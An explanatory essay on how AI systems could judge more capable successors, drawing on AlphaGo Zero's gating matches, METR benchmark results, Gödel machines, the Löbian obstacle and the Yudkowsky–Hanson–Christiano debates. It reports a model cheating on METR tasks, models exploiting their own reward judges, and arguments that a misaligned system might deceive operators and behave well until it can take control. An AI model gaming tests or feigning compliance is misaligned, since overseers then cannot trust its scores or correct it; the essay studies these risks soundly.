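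OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI then had to audit that benchmark too.

### One model, three results

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures them by a 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The time horizon is not how long the model runs, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

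In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
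|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The first row follows METR's usual practice. It may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. The last row credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

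So a program scored the tasks, but people had to decide which scores to accept. A gating match in Go requires no such decision, because any legal win counts. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, this kind of cheating becomes more common and harder to notice as models get stronger, which would make the scores least reliable for the models developers most want to compare.

METR's tasks are also becoming too short. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours and said this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task, further improvement barely changes its score, just as a Go program's win rate barely changes if it already beats a much weaker opponent nearly every time. A game program can play its previous version instead of the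 weaker opponent, but people have to write longer tasks for METR and find out how long they take.

### Voters and models as judges

For many uses of a chatbot, no test can determine which answer is better. On the Arena website, users compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns these votes into ratings on an Elo-style scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the ratings of the leading companies' best models in March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI.

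The eight-point gap between the first two means that users would prefer Anthropic's model about 51.2 per cent of the time. With only direct votes between the two as evidence, it would take about 7,500 to put that lead two standard errors above an even score. More votes can make the rating more precise, but it would still measure preference, and voters may like a fluent answer that is wrong. If their preferences change, the ratings can change even though the models haven't.

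*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique, argued that some companies had tested several private versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a standard error of 5 points. The highest-rated one will look about 8 points better than it is, as large as the gap between first and second place in March 2026. The remedy is the same as for networks that pass a gating match: measure the chosen version again, using only new votes.

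Using a model in place of the voters is cheaper, but the verdict then depends on that model's weaknesses. Chen and colleagues report that models trained on rewards from their own judgement learn to exploit it. The score then rises whether or not the answers have improved.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how far its AI research has been automated, using its own models as raters. The index doesn't decide which model the company keeps, so the models have less opportunity to exploit it. But a model from the same family may share the blind spots of the one whose work it rates. If the company changes the rating model between editions, the index may also rise because the new model gives higher ratings to the same work. Comparing the ratings with independent human ratings of the same work would show how serious these problems are.

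Anthropic has a reason to look for this kind of evidence. In *When AI builds itself*, it argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Asking employees doesn't settle the matter either. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

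## Can a system recognise a successor better than itself?

When nobody can check a successor's work, the system it would replace may have to judge it instead. A sceptical argument about self-improving AI holds that this can't work beyond a certain point:

1. To improve itself, a system must be able to tell better designs from worse ones.
2. Judging a design takes at least as much ability as the design has.
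3. A system therefore can't recognise a design more able than itself, and its own ability limits how far it can improve.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, makes a similar case more tentatively. He points out that a change to general-purpose software may help in one area and do harm in another, so it is hard to tell whether the new version is better. He considers the field's fundamental open problem to be whether any system can deliberately invent a more capable one. He also mentions critics who think self-improvement would need greater-than-human ability to get started.

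*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) argues formally that an idealised agent is more intelligent than an agent it designs. It measures intelligence by the size of the ordinals an agent knows, which are numbers that continue the counting sequence past infinity. The designer knows its creation's full source code, and from that code it can work out an ordinal larger than any its creation knows. The argument doesn't apply if two agents each write half of the successor's code and keep their halves secret from each other.

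This measure ignores time, as does the objection that a person could work out Deep Blue's moves with pen and paper. The argument therefore doesn't rule out successors that are better at practical tasks.

### The step that fails in Go

AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to step 2. The current best network played in every gating match but did not judge the result. Its search evaluated positions that the candidate might reach only to choose its own replies. Another part of the program applied the rules and counted wins. That part could not play Go, and it would have worked just as well for two players far stronger than either network.

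Step 2 is more plausible if the judge has to examine the design or the moves without seeing results. Even then, step 3 doesn't follow, because a judge can be useful without being reliable. Suppose proposed changes are equally likely to make a program one point stronger or one point weaker. If the judge accepts 60 per cent of the good changes and 40 per cent of the bad ones, the program gains an average of 0.2 points per accepted change.

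The judge may become less accurate as the designs improve. If it accepted only 45 per cent of the good changes and 55 per cent of the bad ones, each accepted change would lose 0.1 points on average. Agreement with professional moves became misleading in this way when it ranked DeepMind's human-trained network above stronger self-taught ones. So the sceptical conclusion may still hold for a system that can rely only on its own judgement.

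### The rule book as judge

The sceptic's best reply is that AlphaGo Zero identified stronger successors using the rules of Go and a count of wins, both of which people had supplied. On this view, the case shows that external verification works but leaves open whether a system can judge its own successor.

In a critique on MIRI's website of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's approach, Yudkowsky describes what might happen without the rule book. Imagine a network that finds slightly better Go moves the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, then lets it run further and trains another network on the result. If running longer stops helping at some point, this procedure can't detect it, because the only measure of progress is the network's own estimate of how well it is doing. Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo avoided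 this problem because its search ended in a "crisp formal loss function", meaning an exact measure of success.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a pattern that supports the sceptic's reply. Its survey sorts 55 self-improvement loops into levels, where checking results takes more resources at higher levels. Fifty-three of the loops are in the first three levels, and eight domains have no loops. The paper concludes that self-improvement can enter only domains where results can be checked, so anyone who wants to extend it should build verifiers. The survey can't rule out self-improvement reaching the other domains later, since researchers also tend to start where they can demonstrate success.

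### What Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano concluded

The best-known discussion of AlphaGo Zero's wider meaning was about how fast AI might improve. Yudkowsky had long argued, against the economist Robin Hanson, that a single AI system could quickly overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counts the program as evidence for his side because it discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and became stronger, with a simpler design than its predecessors. Within two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far above human level. Yudkowsky stresses that this happened without a system improving its own ability to make improvements, which is what he means by self-improvement.

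He grants that Go is "a closed system allowing for self-play". He also anticipates the reply that some facts about the outside world are slow to learn, however fast a machine thinks. That reply matters for recognising successors, because if each of AlphaGo Zero's 700 or so gating matches had needed a year-long trial in the real world, its three-day run would have taken about 700 years.

Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like sorting algorithms or linear regression, which also outperform people at particular tasks. He expected a system with abilities as broad as the world economy to need complicated combinations of many tools, so he considered another simple one weak evidence that such a system was near. Language models have since done a wide range of tasks with one general design, which is arguably better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than a Go program could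 be. But if Hanson is right about complexity, successors will also be harder to recognise. A change to one part of a complicated system can harm another, as Yampolskiy feared, and counting wins would not be enough to decide whether the change was worth making.

Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, is more interested in how AlphaGo Zero produced its successors, which it did by training its network to imitate the search. He proposes doing the same with a system that answers questions. The system would break a hard question into parts, answer each part and combine the answers. A new version would then learn to give the combined answer directly.

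In this scheme, confidence in a successor comes from how it was made. If a system is trustworthy and stays trustworthy when it thinks longer, a successor that imitates its longer thinking should be trustworthy too. LessWrong's entry on Vingean reflection makes a related point about chess. A player that could reason about its own thinking would not spend another minute on a move if it expected that minute's thoughts to aim at losing. It can't know in advance what those thoughts will be, so deciding to think longer is a small case of trusting a better version of itself.

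A reader objected that in Go someone eventually wins, which keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was in general "better-grounded" than his proposal, because a simulated game has a winner even if both players move at random. He told Yudkowsky that his own method could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked. He didn't see this as a serious weakness, since he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. AlphaGo Zero's success provides no evidence for that expectation, which is about human judgement.

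### Acceptance by proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would accept a change to its code only after proving that the change raises its expected utility, a measure of how well it can expect to achieve its goal. If its axioms are true, every accepted change is an improvement by that measure, even in situations nobody has tested, which no gating match can guarantee. Proofs also count against step 2 of the sceptical argument, because a simple program can check each line of a proof it could never have found.

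A machine that must prove a change is useful before accepting it will miss some improvements. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) quotes Schmidhuber's 2006 admission that even unlimited computing power would not help with improvements whose value the machine cannot prove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that any gate requiring such a proof misses infinitely many improvements. To prove that a new program is better, the gate must prove that the old one fails. But the old program may fail by running forever, which nobody can confirm by watching it run. A proof can sometimes confirm it, but no fixed proof system covers every case.

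Moser and colleagues also prove that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and nothing else if candidates can be any program. Suppose the old program fails at some task, and a candidate contains a copy of the gate. The candidate runs the copy on itself, then fails at the task if the copy accepts it and succeeds if the copy rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't solve the problem, and hiding the gate's code only makes such a candidate harder to build.

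This limit differs from the sceptic's because it applies to every automatic gate, however capable. It has little bearing on Go, where a network does a fixed amount of computation for each position and can't run a 400-game match inside itself. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be exact if it limits both the number of candidates and the time each one gets. But it is then exact only about how the candidates perform within that time.

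In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how a system could justify high confidence in a more intelligent successor. They call this reasoning Vingean reflection. Existing methods could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but an artificial general running a whole war would come up with strategies that nobody had listed. By Vinge's principle, the parent system can't work out all its successor's actions in advance, so it has to reason more abstractly. It might conclude that its successor's methods are sound because they are similar to its own, which it considers sound.

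That argument fails in formal logic. Löb's theorem implies that if a system can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. Soares and Fallenstein call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It is perhaps the closest thing to a sound version of the sceptical argument, but it concerns formal trust in a successor's reasoning and doesn't prevent the successor from being more able.

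Soares and Fallenstein report partial solutions in simplified models, but note that many of these obstacles remain in early attempts to replace certainty with probabilities. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. This weaker guarantee lacks the main advantage of a proof and is closer to what a test can offer.

### What past results leave uncertain

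A gating match can show that a candidate is probably stronger than its opponent under the conditions of the match. This is usually enough for choosing a Go network, because rare mistakes hardly affect its win rate and the worst they can do is lose a game.

Where a rare mistake could do great harm, the same amount of testing proves much less. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has only a 4 per cent chance of appearing in 400 tests. Even if all 400 tests succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.75 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. If failures are irreversible, the tests may be too dangerous to run, and a later match cannot undo a wrong decision.

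These figures also hold only if future situations resemble the tests. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that a system may improve on a finite set of benchmarks but can't in general certify its own ability on tasks it has never seen.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. The circuit did well in the test, but it would presumably have failed in a room without computers.

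Scores can also mislead when nothing unusual happens. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates, each of which raises the measured score and lowers the true one. The table applies their construction to ten tasks with a time limit, where each update speeds up one task and breaks another.

| Updates accepted | Solved within the limit (measured score) | Solved too late to count | Failed | True score |
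|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A gate with this time limit would accept all five updates. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. DeepMind's slow matches against AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master served this purpose for AlphaGo Zero.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even extensive testing isn't enough when the stakes are very high. They also want a precise account of the problem a system is meant to solve and why we should expect the system to solve it. For chess, the definition of checkmate and the idea of searching a tree of possible moves supplied much of that account before anyone had a strong program. They see no comparable theory for general intelligence.

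Proofs have a weakness too, because they apply only to a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. A proof about an idealised oscillator would not have covered radio signals from other computers. A careful developer would have reason to want both proofs and real-world tests, since tests can reveal that something is missing from the model and proofs can cover cases within the model that nobody has tested.

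### Ability and aims

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares predicting that Kasparov will win to predicting that a friend driving you through an unfamiliar city will reach the airport. The passenger can't predict the turns but can predict the arrival. To do so, the passenger must believe that the friend knows the city, can plan a route and wants the passenger to catch the flight. If the friend secretly wanted the passenger to stay, better driving and planning would make a missed flight more likely.

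This problem does not matter in a gating match because winning is the whole aim of the game. A Go network that chose attractive patterns over winning moves would fail the test if it lost enough games as a result, and the habit would be harmless if it lost none. Outside games, a successor may do everything the test measures and also do something nobody wanted.

In his critique of Christiano on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves Rubik's cubes. Anyone can check its solutions and count its moves. But the program might also manipulate the computer's memory to make the computer send out mobile phone signals, and testing the solutions would not reveal this. Showing that the program does nothing else is much harder than showing that it solves cubes.

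In Go, a stronger candidate gives a clearer result because it wins more games, but a more able successor with different aims could make its test results less informative. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a highly intelligent system with the wrong goals would have reasons to deceive its operators. If the operators punished it for trying to take control, it might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed.

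Yampolskiy asks whether some parts of a self-improving system, such as its encoded goals and the module that verifies changes, would have to stay the same in every generation. A system that removed its own biases might also remove restrictions its programmers had added on purpose. A proof that the original code is safe would not apply to the rewritten code, though he suspects that repeating a proof after a small change is easier than writing a new one.

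Christiano's answer to the Rubik's cube problem is to have a more capable system examine the new one's internal workings as well as its output. This overseer could be a version of the same system with more time or more copies. For judging a successor's aims, then, Christiano accepts something close to step 2 of the sceptical argument, and tries to satisfy it by making the judge stronger before each new successor arrives.

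Yudkowsky doubts that the stronger judge would keep the good intentions of its parts. If thousands of well-meaning people each carried out one small step of a calculation, they might all be unaware of what the whole calculation was for. Christiano replied that harmful aims come from particular pressures in training, which he hopes to avoid when combining the parts. He acknowledged that it is hard to oversee the new system and to find situations where it might fail, and suggested testing the disagreement with experiments on simple tasks.
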